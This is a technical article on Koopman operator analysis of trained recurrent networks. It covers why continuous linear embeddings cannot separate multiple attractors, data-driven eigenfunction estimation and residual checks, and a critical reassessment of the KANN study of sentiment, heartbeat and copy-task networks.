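Arathoon and Kvalheim's planar example with two equilibria is not ruled out because it fails the second condition. According to Liu and colleagues, it has trajectories that do not stay in a compact set either forwards or backwards in time. A sphere rotating about an axis also has just two equilibria, the poles. Its motion follows a linear equation in three dimensions, and the inclusion of the sphere in space is a one-to-one map into that linear system. This is possible because the sphere fails the third condition, since every circle of latitude is a separate ω-limit set and there are uncountably many of them. *Linearizability of flows by embeddings* (2023), a companion paper to the counterexample, finds that if all equilibria on a compact surface are isolated, a continuously differentiable embedding into a linear system is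 possible only on a sphere, a torus, a Klein bottle or a projective plane.

The theorem usually applies to trained memory networks. In a continuous-time flip-flop network with bounded activity, trajectories remain in a compact region, and if the network has finitely many fixed points and no other limit sets, the third condition also holds. No continuous, finite-dimensional linear model can then represent all its memories exactly and keep them distinct. A single eigenfunction with real λ maps the network's state into a one-dimensional linear system, so if it is continuous and finite everywhere, it has the same value at every memory. The theorem does not cover line attractors, because they have uncountably many fixed points, and the linear network with the conserved sum h₁ + h₂ already has an exact linear description.

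Allowing the map to be discontinuous removes the obstacle but also much of the benefit. Liu and colleagues construct a one-to-one map for dx/dt = x(1 − x²)/(1 + x²), which has the same three fixed points as the worked example. Their linear system is du/dt = v, dv/dt = 0. Each of the four intervals between and beyond the fixed points has its own value of v, and u tracks time along the trajectory. The fixed points map to separate points on the line v = 0. The map is exact, but it is discontinuous at every fixed point, so states close to an attractor are mapped far from it in the linear system.

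The theorem also limits models learned from data. Liu and colleagues show that a continuous F that separates at least two ω-limit sets cannot fit sampled pairs of successive states without error once there are enough samples. This holds if the sampling interval is short enough and the samples eventually fill the region. Polynomials and standard neural networks are continuous, so a perfect fit in this limit merges the attractors. A fit to finite data with some remaining error can still keep them apart by changing steeply between samples on either side of the separatrix. Its error is then concentrated near the boundary and may add little to an average over recorded states.

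## How are eigenfunctions estimated from recorded hidden states?

We can rarely write down a trained network's eigenfunctions, so researchers approximate them from recorded hidden states. The standard method is to choose a finite list of observables and look for combinations that are each multiplied by a constant factor at every step, using one least-squares fit and one eigenvalue computation. The computation always returns eigenvalues, even if the network has no eigenfunction of the chosen form, so the harder part is deciding which eigenvalues to trust.

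### The procedure

1. **Collect pairs.** Hold the input constant, run the network, and record pairs of successive hidden states, h and F(h). They can come from one long run or many short ones.
2. **Choose observables.** Pick q functions of the hidden state and stack their values in a column g(h). The list of functions is the dictionary.
3. **Fit a matrix.** Put the columns g(h) side by side in a matrix G₀ and the columns g(F(h)), in the same order, in G₁. Then compute K = G₁G₀⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. This K minimises the total squared error in G₁ ≈ KG₀.
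4. **Take left eigenvectors.** Find the rows ξᵀ that satisfy ξᵀK = μξᵀ.
5. **Form the eigenfunctions.** Each row gives φ(h) = ξᵀg(h), with λ = ln μ/Δt.

The reason for using left eigenvectors is visible in one line:

φ(F(h)) = ξᵀg(F(h)) ≈ ξᵀK g(h) = μ ξᵀg(h) = μφ(h).

The only approximation is replacing g(F(h)) with Kg(h). *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems* (Colbrook and Townsend, 2021) stores each state's observables in a row instead of a column. This transposes K, so the paper's eigenfunctions come from right eigenvectors.

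A small nonlinear system shows the procedure at work. Let the new h₁ be 0.9h₁ and the new h₂ be 0.5h₂ + 0.31h₁². With the observables h₁, h₂ and h₁², and enough varied pairs, the fit is exact:

K = [[0.9, 0, 0], [0, 0.5, 0.31], [0, 0, 0.81]].

The row (0, 1, −1) is a left eigenvector with eigenvalue μ = 0.5, so h₂ − h₁² halves at every step. For example, when the network moves from (1, 2) to (0.9, 1.31), h₂ − h₁² goes from 1 to 0.5.

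### What each choice of observables assumes

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) uses the unit activities as observables. It assumes that a single linear map advances the hidden state, which is reasonable close to one fixed point. In the small system above, DMD cannot represent the eigenfunction h₂ − h₁² because h₁² is not among its observables. If h₁ and h₂ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, DMD returns the correct eigenvalue, μ = 0.5, but the wrong eigenfunction, h₂. For networks with many units, DMD usually keeps only the few activity patterns with the largest variance, which can discard a slow pattern that varies little.

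Extended DMD (EDMD) adds nonlinear observables, such as polynomials, sines and cosines, or bumps centred on chosen states. It assumes that the full set of observables, called the dictionary, is nearly closed under the dynamics, meaning that one step of the network should turn each observable into a linear combination of those in the dictionary. Adding observables can make the dictionary less closed. Mezić and colleagues demonstrate this with a system in which x₁ becomes 0.9x₁ and x₂ becomes 0.4(sin x₂ + x₁²) + 0.01x₂². With the observables 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁², the worst relative error in advancing any combination by one step is 4.8 percent. Adding x₂² raises it to 82.3 percent, because the step turns x₂² into functions that the dictionary doesn't contain.

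The number of observables is another obstacle. A network with 1,000 units has 501,501 monomials of degree 2 or less, counting the constant. Researchers therefore reduce the number of dimensions first or use kernel EDMD, which has one observable for each recorded state.

Delay embedding stacks several successive measurements into one column. If we record only the network's output, this assumes that a long enough history of outputs determines the hidden state. If we record every unit, stacking h, F(h) and F(F(h)) adds nonlinear functions of h that the network itself computes. The list of functions must still be nearly closed, meaning that each function's value one step later is approximately a linear combination of the functions' current values.

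A neural network can also learn the observables. An influential early version is the autoencoder of Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2017), in *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*. An encoder E maps the state to a few coordinates, a matrix K advances them, and a decoder D maps them back. Training reduces three errors at once:

- **Reconstruction:** the difference between h and D(E(h)).
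- **Linearity:** the difference between E(F(h)) and K E(h), and the same over several steps.
- **Prediction:** the difference between F(h) and D(K E(h)), and the same over several steps.

On a two-variable system with one fixed point, Lusch and colleagues recovered the correct eigenvalues, −0.05 and −1. A pendulum was harder because its frequency changes continuously with its energy, so they added a second network that sets the eigenvalues of K from the current state. The resulting coordinates rotate at different rates on different trajectories, so they are not eigenfunctions with a single λ.

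Su, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KoopGen* that DMD, EDMD and most learned versions assume that some finite set of observables is closed under the dynamics. Chaotic systems generally have no useful set of this kind, and such a set of continuous observables cannot separate the memories of a typical flip-flop network. Su and colleagues let the matrix vary with the state, and their model predicted two high-dimensional chaotic systems better than the model by Lusch and colleagues. But better forecasts from a changing matrix do not provide an eigenfunction that marks a basin.

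### How false eigenvalues arise

*Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* (Conradie, Boullé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of error in fitted eigenvalues. Estimation error comes from finite or noisy data, and numerical error comes from rounding and unstable computation. Projection error comes from a dictionary that is not closed, and more data will not remove it.

*Learn Locally, Extend Globally* (Netto, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a false eigenvalue and how to correct it. The system is a power generator connected to a large electrical grid. Its state consists of the rotor angle δ and the speed ω, both measured from a stable equilibrium at which the generator runs in step with the grid. The stable manifolds of two saddles bound the equilibrium's basin, so the geometry resembles that of a memory network.

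The dictionary contained δ, ω, sin δ, cos δ, ω sin δ and ω cos δ. At the equilibrium h*, cos δ is 1 and the other observables are zero. A fitted φ with μ ≠ 1 is zero at h*, like an exact eigenfunction, if the matrix satisfies Kg(h*) = g(h*). Because cos δ is not zero at h*, the least-squares matrix satisfied this condition only approximately, and the fit produced a spurious eigenvalue of 0.0529. Netto and colleagues replaced cos δ with cos δ − 1 in both observables that contained it. Every observable was then zero at h*, so the condition held automatically, and the spurious eigenvalue disappeared.

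This centring works for only one equilibrium. In a network with several memories, an observable that is zero at one memory is usually nonzero at the others. We can still test a fitted eigenfunction by evaluating it at every known fixed point, where it should be close to zero unless its μ is close to 1.

### Residuals

The equation ξᵀK = μξᵀ holds for false eigenvalues as well as true ones, so checking it is no help. A useful test compares φ with the network's actual dynamics. Netto and colleagues use the relative residual

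ε(h) = |∇φ(h)·f(h) − λφ(h)| / |λφ(h)|,

which compares the true rate of change of φ at a state with the rate that λ predicts. The test needs the equation f, which is available for a trained continuous-time network. The ratio is undefined for λ = 0, so it can't test functions that label basins.

Netto and colleagues found that accurate eigenvalues did not imply accurate eigenfunctions away from the data, which is why a residual at each state is useful. They fitted several dictionaries to 7,200 pairs recorded close to the equilibrium. All the dictionaries recovered the leading pair of eigenvalues to within 1.3 percent in frequency and 3.6 percent in decay rate, but the eigenfunctions were much less alike. The researchers looked for the largest region, bounded by a level set of |φ|, in which |φ| decreases along every trajectory. Such a region lies inside the basin, and it covered 55.9 percent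 of the basin with polynomials up to degree six but 0.2 percent with the six centred observables.

Residual DMD, which Colbrook and Townsend introduced, needs only recorded pairs. For a candidate φ and μ it computes

res² = Σ w |φ(F(h)) − μφ(h)|² / Σ w |φ(h)|²,

where the sums run over the pairs and the weights w are equal for random samples. In the small system above, the false eigenfunction h₂ with μ = 0.5 has a residual of 0.24, and the true one, h₂ − h₁², has a residual of 0. The method then discards every candidate whose residual exceeds a chosen tolerance ε. *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) applied it to simulated and measured fluid flows, including the vortices behind a cylinder.

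Colbrook and Townsend proved that, as the number of pairs grows, the eigenvalues that survive lie in the ε-pseudospectrum of the Koopman operator. Roughly, these are the numbers z for which some observable changes by the factor z in one step, up to a relative error of ε. The theorem concerns the infinite-dimensional operator itself, not the fitted matrix, so it does rule out false eigenvalues in this sense. Its guarantee has several limits:

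- **Finite data.** The sums must converge to averages over the sampling distribution. With independent random samples, the error typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs.
- **Missing eigenvalues.** The method filters what EDMD has already found. In one example, EDMD returns only the eigenvalue 0 although the true spectrum is the whole unit circle. For any ε below 1 the filter then leaves nothing. A second algorithm avoids this by searching a grid of values of z for observables with small residuals.
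- **Distance to the spectrum.** If the operator is normal, meaning that it commutes with its adjoint, the residual bounds the distance from μ to the true spectrum. The operator of a network that contracts onto attractors is generally not normal, and a small residual may then belong to a μ far from any true eigenvalue.
- **Unsampled states.** The residual is an average over the sampling distribution. It carries no information about regions with no samples.

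The residual can be misleadingly small for eigenvalues near 1, which matter most for memory. A constant function has μ = 1 and zero residual, and adding a large enough constant to any bounded observable makes its residual at μ = 1 arbitrarily small, because the numerator stays the same while the denominator grows. Dividing by the standard deviation of φ instead of its overall size prevents this.

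### Training observables on residuals

Since 2025, several groups have used the residual to train the observables as well as to filter the results. *ResKoopNet* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) minimises the sum of the squared residuals over all eigenpairs by alternately updating K and the neural network that computes the observables. The dictionary always includes the constant function and the state variables, which helps to avoid trivial solutions. On a frictionless pendulum, whose spectrum lies on the unit circle, the method recovered the circle with 300 observables, while residual DMD with a fixed dictionary needed about 460.

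Training only to minimize residuals can produce observables that are almost copies of one another. G₀ is then ill-conditioned, so tiny changes in the data produce large changes in K and its eigenvalues. Coote and Colbrook (2026), in *Residual-Guided Dictionary Learning for Spectrally Accurate Koopman Approximation*, therefore add a penalty on the condition number, which measures this sensitivity. Their dictionaries gave fewer false eigenvalues and lower forecast errors than standard fixed dictionaries on both dissipative and conservative systems. The dissipative results are more relevant to networks with attractors than the pendulum is.

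*Understanding Latent-Dimension Scaling in Dynamical-System Learning through Spectral Reliability* (2026) compared training to minimize residuals with training for prediction on six systems. With its two-stage training scheme, the eigenvalues of residual-trained models stayed where residuals were small in all six. Models trained to predict the next values of their observables also had eigenvalues scattered across regions with large residuals. The contrast was weaker for one chaotic system, Lorenz-96, where most eigenvalues of a prediction-trained model lay near 1 and had small residuals.

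### Two attractors recorded at rest

Even a zero residual can accompany a badly wrong basin boundary. Consider

dx/dt = −(x + 1)x(x − 3),

which has attractors at −1 and 3 and a separatrix at 0. The separatrix is not halfway between the attractors. Suppose that we record the system only after it has settled, and use the observables 1 and x. The pairs are (−1, −1) and (3, 3), so

G₀ = G₁ = [[1, 1], [−1, 3]],

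and K is the identity matrix. Every combination a + bx is then an eigenfunction with μ = 1 and zero residual.

The balanced function x − 1, a natural choice for labeling the two memories, misassigns every state between 0 and 1, a quarter of the distance between the attractors. It equals −2 at the attractor at −1 and 2 at the attractor at 3, and its sign changes at 1. It therefore assigns the state 0.5 to the attractor at −1, although the derivative there is 1.875 and the state moves up to 3. The functions x − 2 and x + 0.5 fit just as well and put the boundary at 2 and −0.5, so there is no reason in the data to prefer x − 1.

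A single transient reveals the error. Starting from 0.5, x − 1 reaches zero after about 0.18 time units and then turns positive, whereas an eigenfunction with μ = 1 must stay constant. More recordings at rest would not reveal the error, because held-out pairs would also have zero residual and predictions over any number of steps would be perfect.

Now suppose that we sample states evenly between −1 and 3 and fit dx/dt itself as a combination of 1 and x. Mezić and colleagues describe this variant, generator EDMD, for continuous-time systems. The least-squares result is

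dx/dt ≈ 1.6x + 1.07,

which gives the eigenfunction x + 0.67 with λ = 1.6. Its zero is at −0.67, so the boundary is still wrong, this time on the other side. The exact eigenfunction that vanishes smoothly at the separatrix is x/(|x + 1|^¾ |x − 3|^¼), with λ = 3, and no straight line resembles it near the attractors. The difference is that the error is now visible. The root-mean-square residual is 52 percent of the root-mean-square size of λφ, a clear sign that the dictionary is too small.

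The approach can work with larger dictionaries and transient data. Mezić and colleagues applied EDMD to a damped Duffing oscillator, which has attractors at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a saddle at the origin. They used 10,000 starting states on a grid and three dictionaries: polynomials up to degree seven, 300 Fourier features and 600 radial bumps. With each dictionary, they took the eigenfunction whose eigenvalue was closest to 1, excluding the constant function. Its sign approximately separated the two basins, and the three estimates were very similar. They report getting these results reliably only with large samples and large dictionaries.

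The oscillator is an easier case than the asymmetric example because reversing the signs of both variables leaves its equations unchanged. Every function that changes sign under this reversal is zero at the saddle. Without such a symmetry, zero is no more meaningful than any other level, because adding a constant to an eigenfunction with μ = 1 gives another eigenfunction with μ = 1. An exact basin label jumps between two values at the separatrix, so any threshold between them marks the same boundary, but a smooth approximation changes gradually, so its boundary depends on the threshold.

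### Which states to sample

For trained networks, it is most important to record transients, especially from states between the attractors. A memory network spends most of a trial near a stored memory, so ordinary recordings contain few such transients. Pairs recorded while a pulse is on don't help, because the network follows different dynamics under that input. In an artificial network, we can set the hidden state directly, switch the input to its constant value, and record the path to the attractor. The starting states should be close to those the network reaches during its task, or the fit will describe regions the network never uses.

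Recordings that start late can also hide fast eigenfunctions within one basin. In the small system at the start, h₂ − h₁² halves at each step, so after ten steps it has fallen by a factor of about 1,000. If we record only from then on, nearly all states lie on the curve h₂ = h₁², along which h₂ is multiplied by 0.81 at each step. The data then contain almost no information about μ = 0.5. Mezić and colleagues similarly note that data from a single trajectory reveal only the eigenvalues of motion on the attractor.

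Wider sampling is not enough by itself. Netto and colleagues repeated their fits with 200 trajectories that started across much of the generator's basin rather than close to the equilibrium. They then could not certify more than 0.1 percent of the basin with any of their dictionaries. States far from the equilibrium dominated the least-squares fit, and the dictionaries could not represent the dynamics there. Richer dictionaries can make the fit poorly conditioned. In the local data, the condition number of G₀ rose from 7 × 10⁴ for the six centred observables to 7 × 10⁹ when the researchers added products of these observables. The range of the samples and the size of the dictionary have to grow together, and the conditioning has to be monitored.

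### Checks that a reader can demand

A fit can have a tiny residual on its own training data. Colbrook (2024), in *Another look at Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, notes that the ordinary residual is zero when there are no more snapshot pairs than observables, which is always the case in kernel EDMD without further reduction. The usual remedy is to fit on one part of the data and compute residuals on another, although Colbrook also derives a different residual that avoids the split. *Resolvent-Based Singular-Value Diagnostics for Data-Driven Koopman Finite Sections* (2025) used 30 training pairs per observable and evaluated on a separate sample of 100,000 states. For hidden states, the split should separate whole trajectories, because neighbouring states on one trajectory are nearly duplicates.

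The residual should also be reported separately for transients, because the overall residual can be small even when the error on them is large. For example, if transients make up 1 percent of the pairs, and φ has a relative error of 50 percent on them and none elsewhere, the overall residual is only 5 percent, assuming the typical size of φ is the same in both groups.

**Prediction over many steps.** The test is whether φ after n steps equals μⁿ times its starting value. Errors in μ that hardly affect one step become visible over many. Conradie and colleagues state that a one-step residual of ε leads to an error of order nε after n steps. The error is at most nε, relative to the size of φ, if |μ| is at most 1 and the Koopman operator never increases the average size of an observable. Contraction onto an attractor can violate the last condition, because it gathers many sampled states in a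 small region where φ may be inaccurate. Testing on long held-out runs is therefore safer than extrapolating from one step. The test should advance φ without recomputing the observables from predicted states, since recomputing them can hide accumulated error.

**Stability across dictionaries and samples.** Repeating the fit with different observables and trajectories shows which results depend on arbitrary choices. The comparison should include the eigenfunctions and the basins they assign, because the generator's eigenvalues agreed closely while its eigenfunctions did not. Agreement alone is still weak evidence. Coote and Colbrook warn that false eigenvalues can persist across different discretisations, and samples that lack transients can all give the same wrong boundary. An easy further test for an artificial network is to start it at states on both sides of the proposed boundary and see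 where it settles. In the asymmetric example, a single run from 0.5 would be enough to reject x − 1.

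## What did Koopman analysis find in networks trained on text and heartbeats?

Naiman and Azencot (2023), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks*, introduced KANN (Koopman Analysis of Neural Networks), a method for analysing trained networks using fitted Koopman eigenvalues. To their knowledge, it was the first use of Koopman theory to understand networks that had already been trained, as earlier studies had applied the theory to the training process. They analysed networks that classify film reviews, reconstruct heartbeats and copy digits. Their main claim about attractors is that the film-review network has an attractor of higher dimension than the single line found in earlier work. The fitted eigenvalues are compatible with that claim but don't establish it.

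### The recipe

1. Run the network on a batch of sequences, record the hidden states and discard the inputs.
2. Project each state h on the principal components of the recorded states, the columns of a matrix B. This gives the coordinates z = Bᵀh.
3. Fit one matrix C by least squares so that z(t+1)ᵀ ≈ z(t)ᵀC.
4. Diagonalise C, which gives eigenvalues μⱼ and vectors vⱼ with Cvⱼ = μⱼvⱼ.
5. Compute |zᵀvⱼ| for every state. This projection magnitude measures how strongly component j is present.

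The procedure is a version of DMD, and φⱼ(h) = zᵀvⱼ is the fitted eigenfunction. Let V be the matrix with columns vⱼ. Naiman and Azencot call the rows of V⁻¹ "Koopman eigenvectors", but these rows are the Koopman modes.

Principal components are weighted sums of unit activities, so every φⱼ is linear in the hidden state. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so it can't follow a curved line attractor or a curved separatrix, and it is no more flexible than the linearisation at one fixed point. Naiman and Azencot call their method global, in contrast to fixed-point analysis, and it is global in the sense that it draws on states from everywhere the network went.

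### Four slow eigenvalues

The sentiment network had one layer of 256 gated recurrent units (GRUs) and learned to label reviews from the IMDB film site as positive or negative. Its test accuracy was 87 percent. Naiman and Azencot took 64 random test reviews, padded to 1,000 steps with zeros, and found four eigenvalues with magnitude above 0.99:

| μ | Time constant, in steps | Fraction left after 1,000 steps |
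|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | about 10,000 | 90% |
| 0.9965 | 285 | 3% |
| 0.9942 ± 0.0035i (two eigenvalues) | 172 | 0.3% |

The complex pair of eigenvalues implies a rotation with a period of about 1,785 steps, longer than the padded review. It turns only 35 degrees in one time constant, so the data show no visible oscillation. Two real eigenvalues that are close together can become a complex pair if the matrix changes by a few thousandths.

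The largest time constant is also uncertain. An eigenvalue that rounds to 0.9999 could have a time constant anywhere from about 6,700 to 20,000 steps, and it is hard to distinguish from a permanent memory with only 1,000 steps of data. The eigenvalues also depend on the choice of basis. When Naiman and Azencot changed how they computed the principal components, the leading eigenvalues moved by 0.003 on average, which is about as large as the gaps between them. A drop of that size would reduce the time constant of an eigenvalue of 0.9965 from 285 steps to 153. Switching to a Fourier basis moved the eigenvalues by 0.02 on average.

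### The line attractor found earlier

Maheswaranathan and colleagues had studied the same task in 2019 with fixed-point analysis. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three review datasets, including IMDB. For each architecture, they found about 500 approximate fixed points with the input set to zero. In their main example, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) trained on Yelp reviews, these points lay along a curve, so one coordinate was enough to locate each point. When they started the network from states it had visited during the task and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

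The position along the curve stores the network's current estimate of the text's sentiment. Multiplying each word's immediate effect on the hidden state by the left eigenvector of the slowest direction shows how the word changes this estimate. Positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. The corresponding right eigenvector pointed along the curve. The network therefore adds up the evidence from positive and negative words by moving along this curve of resting states. Much the same mechanism appeared across architectures and datasets, although the simplest type of network sometimes had a different solution.

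Naiman and Azencot contrast their four eigenvalues with the "single dominant component" of the 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because the 2019 network's Jacobians had two other eigenvalues besides the slowest one, with time constants of about 100 tokens, right at KANN's cutoff of 0.99. Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose to analyse only the slowest.

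### Does the attractor have more than one dimension?

Those Jacobian eigenvalues are evidence that sentiment networks can have several slow directions. They come from the network's equations at zero input, so neither padding nor the statistics of the reviews can have produced them. But the state may simply return slowly to the line along a slow direction. Such a direction adds a dimension to the attractor only if the state can stay at different positions along it, at least for the length of a review.

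A fitted matrix can have several eigenvalues near 1 even if the attractor is a single line, because the line can curve. Suppose every state on the curve h₂ = h₁² is a fixed point, and we record the network at rest. The best-fitting matrix for h₁ and h₂ is then the identity, which has eigenvalue 1 twice. A curve that bends through four principal components would give it four times. If h₁ instead shrinks to 0.998 of its value at each step, the eigenvalues are 0.998 and its square, 0.996. KANN's eigenvalues don't fit this pattern, because the square of 0.9965 is 0.9930 and the complex pair has magnitude 0.9942. A more complicated curve, or a fit that averages over different conditions, could still produce them.

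Padding pulls the fitted eigenvalues towards 1, because the input is constant during padding and the network comes to rest. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models* (2021), Naiman and Azencot note that fewer than 2 percent of IMDB reviews reach 800 words. Nearly every sequence therefore contains at least 200 steps of padding. Suppose an observable shrinks by a factor of 0.975 per step while the network reads words, and stays constant during padding. If 80 percent of the steps are padding and the observable has the same average size in both phases, least squares gives an eigenvalue of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.975 = 0.995. The apparent time constant is then 200 steps instead of 40.

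KANN discards the inputs, so C describes the network and the reviews together. Naiman and Azencot justify this by treating the text as the output of an unknown dynamical system and the hidden states as observations of that system. But persistence in the text can then look like memory in the network. For example, a single unit might follow h(t+1) = 0.9h(t) + x, where x is 1 throughout a positive review and −1 throughout a negative one. The unit settles at 10 or −10, and a fit to the settled states gives μ = 1, although the unit's own memory decays with a time constant of 9.5 steps.

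In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues used a stricter criterion, counting a direction only if it decayed little over an average document and lay within the set of approximate fixed points. Networks that sorted texts into three unordered classes had two such directions, and networks with four classes had three. In general, networks with N unordered classes had N − 1, because they only have to track the relative evidence for the classes. This rule predicts one dimension for classifying reviews as positive or negative, and in 2026 Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues still described binary sentiment networks as moving along a line of stable fixed points.

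The number of slow directions can be lower or higher than the rule predicts. Networks that predicted star ratings on a five-point scale had two slow directions instead of four, and Aitken and colleagues found that weak regularisation, meaning a small penalty on large weights, can increase the dimension. KANN's network could therefore have a two-dimensional attractor. The evidence still favours a line, because the studies that located the resting states found a line and the KANN study did not locate them.

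The most direct test would be to let the network settle, push its state along each of the four modes in turn, hold the input at zero and measure how much of each displacement remains after a few hundred steps. If displacements in two independent directions persist, the attractor has at least two dimensions. The padding could also make it possible to estimate the local dimension of the set of states where the network settles after each review, instead of counting eigenvalues. The fit would also be worth repeating without padding, and again with the word inputs as a separate term. The public code, *KANN*, includes a notebook for the sentiment task, which makes these checks fairly easy.

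### Do the components count positive and negative words?

Naiman and Azencot also propose that the first two components track positive words and the complex pair tracks negative ones. As the network reads a review, the projection magnitude on the first two components rises at words such as "amazing" and "special", and the magnitude on the pair rises at "mess", "waste" and "muddled". However, in one positive review, the projection did not highlight the word "good".

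The input causes these jumps. An exact eigenfunction with μ = 0.9999 would shrink by 0.01 percent at every step regardless of the word, so a visible jump at "mess" violates the eigenfunction equation. The highlighting still suggests that the direction accumulates evidence from words. The 2019 line attractor does this too, so the highlighting doesn't distinguish one dimension from several.

Naiman and Azencot used a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, to identify positive and negative words across the whole test set. They counted how often the projection magnitude, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at least 0.5 at those words. The share was 62.3 percent for positive words and 74.0 percent for negative ones. An LSTM gave 76 and 83 percent, and a simple recurrent network 62 and 55 percent. The measure has no control for neutral words. If the magnitude were also at least 0.5 at 62 percent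 of neutral words, the figure for positive words would carry no information about sentiment.

In the readout test, Naiman and Azencot kept only some components of each hidden state and passed the result through the network's output layer. For all 64 reviews, the output was below 0.5 with the first two components and above 0.5 with the complex pair. They interpret this as confirming that the components have opposite roles. However, neither output distinguishes positive from negative reviews, since each stays on the same side of 0.5 for every review. Two opposed counters could produce these results, but so could two constant offsets. The eigenvalue 0.9999 makes an offset plausible, because a constant function has μ = 1 exactly. Comparing the spread of φ₁ across reviews with its mean would show which explanation is correct.

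### Negation and longer phrases

To study phrases, Naiman and Azencot collected 256 reviews that contained "not bad" or "not good". The eighth component highlighted "not bad", "terribly wrong" and "quite ok". In another batch, with phrases such as "not very bad", the strongest components highlighted single words, the next group pairs, and a weaker group three-word phrases.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, had already identified a mechanism for such phrases in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Words like "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line attractor, into a region where the next words have a different effect. The state then returns to the line within 5 to 10 steps. Most of these displacements lie in a plane and decay with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens along its two axes. An eigenfunction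 that tracks negation should therefore have μ near 0.68 or 0.79, far below the four slow eigenvalues. The plane's axes were not among the top two principal components, so a fit that keeps too few components could miss them.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tested whether the network's accuracy depends on the displacements. When they removed the displacements from the hidden state at every step, accuracy fell by roughly 4 percentage points, about as much as when they shuffled the words of each review. Removing randomly chosen directions barely changed accuracy. KANN's only evidence for the eighth component is that it is active at the right phrases. An equivalent test would remove that component and check whether the network then misclassifies "not bad".

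Another reason to run that test on IMDB is that a network with KANN's 87 percent accuracy may make little use of word order. In the 2019 study, the GRU reached 86.86 percent on IMDB, while a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, reached 88.53 percent.

Naiman and Azencot compared the reviews "not bad and very good" and "very bad and not good", which use the same words in a different order. KANN's predicted paths ended on the correct side in both cases. But its predictions start from the network's hidden states, which already reflect word order.

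### How accurate is the fitted matrix?

To test the fit, Naiman and Azencot predicted each hidden state from the true state one step earlier. The average relative squared error was 0.095 for sentiment, so the typical error was about 31 percent of the size of the state. Their comparison of bases gives 0.0347 for the same task, or about 19 percent. Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported one-step errors of around 10 percent for their LSTM on Yelp, but their approximation used more information, namely the word input and the nearest of many fixed points.

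When Naiman and Azencot passed the predicted states to the output layer, the sentiment label matched the network's own in more than 99 percent of cases. This is a weak test for a memory network. If the state hardly changes from one step to the next, copying the previous state would give nearly the same agreement, so a fitted matrix has to beat that baseline. Small errors also accumulate. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that their linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original when it processed whole documents.

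### Heartbeats

The heartbeat network was an autoencoder in which an LSTM with 64 units compressed a recording of one beat and a second LSTM reconstructed it. The data were 5,000 beats of 140 steps each, about 60 percent of them normal. The network was trained on normal beats, so a large reconstruction error marked a beat as abnormal. This method classified test beats with 98.6 percent accuracy.

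Naiman and Azencot took the encoder's final states for 64 normal beats, kept one complex pair of components at a time and decoded the result. Four pairs reproduced different parts of the beat: the minimum near step 3, the stretch from step 35 to 75, the maximum at step 103 and a lower peak near step 133. Principal components matched these features less well. At step 133, for example, the distance from the true signal was 0.087 for KANN and 1.169 for principal components.

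One problem with the comparison is that a complex pair spans two directions, while each principal component spans one. Another is that the formula for keeping a pair takes the absolute value of every entry in the projection matrix. That matrix is already real for a complex pair, so this step only removes minus signs, and the result is generally no longer a projection onto the pair.

They also examined how well the hidden states separate normal from abnormal beats. They found poor separation in the five strongest Koopman components and concluded that the network encodes every beat as if it were nearly normal. But the original hidden states separated the two classes better, so the poor separation may show only that the five components leave out information the network has.

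On heartbeats, KANN predicted the encoder's next state with a squared error of 0.0056, or about 7 percent before squaring. More than 97 percent of classifications stayed the same when the predicted states replaced the encoder's own. These results describe how the encoder represents a changing signal, but they don't identify its attractors, because Naiman and Azencot did not run the encoder with constant input.

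### The copy task

In the copy task, a network reads three digits, waits through 30 blanks and then outputs the digits. Naiman and Azencot used a 48-unit network whose recurrent weight matrix is orthogonal, so it preserves distances. The network had 100 percent accuracy. The fitted matrix C was also nearly orthogonal, and 44 of its 47 eigenvalues had magnitudes within 0.05 of 1. Each component could represent several digits, depending on its phase.

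This suggests a memory that rotates through state space instead of settling at one stable point for each stored sequence. However, the tolerance of 0.05 is loose, because a component with |μ| = 0.95 loses about 79 percent of its size over 30 blanks.

The prediction test gave much stronger results here than in the other tasks. Naiman and Azencot kept the true hidden states up to some step, generated all later states by applying C repeatedly, and passed the full sequence to the output layer. With only the first three true states, which contain the digits, accuracy was above 80 percent. Linearisation at a single fixed point with blank input gave zero accuracy in most cases, and improved substantially only when it had nearly all the true states. Its Jacobian was almost the identity matrix, so the predicted state hardly changed and could not produce the digits at the right time.

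C could do so partly because the timing was the same in every sequence. A matrix fitted to these states can encode when the digits are due, even if the network relies on an input signal to start its output. Testing the same C on sequences with a different number of blanks would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Later studies

Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, fitted a Koopman model to a trained LSTM and kept the input as a separate term:

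h(t+1) ≈ A h(t) + B x(t+1).

A and B are fitted matrices. Separating them removes the most obvious way to confuse persistent text with persistent memory, though A is still linear if the observables are the unit activities. Termehchi and colleagues used the model to bound the damage from unfamiliar inputs and to modify the network without retraining it. They did not look for attractors.

Other work applies Koopman analysis to transformers, treating each layer as one time step. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) presents a theorem that the eigenvalues of such a model can be recovered from finite data and don't depend on the basis chosen for a given set of observables. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits one matrix to all the layer transitions for a topic and contrasts it with the Jacobian of a layer at a single hidden state. The layers of a standard transformer have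 different weights, so no single map repeats from step to step, and the eigenvalues can't be interpreted directly in terms of attractors.

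## How is an eigenfunction fitted to locate the boundary between basins?

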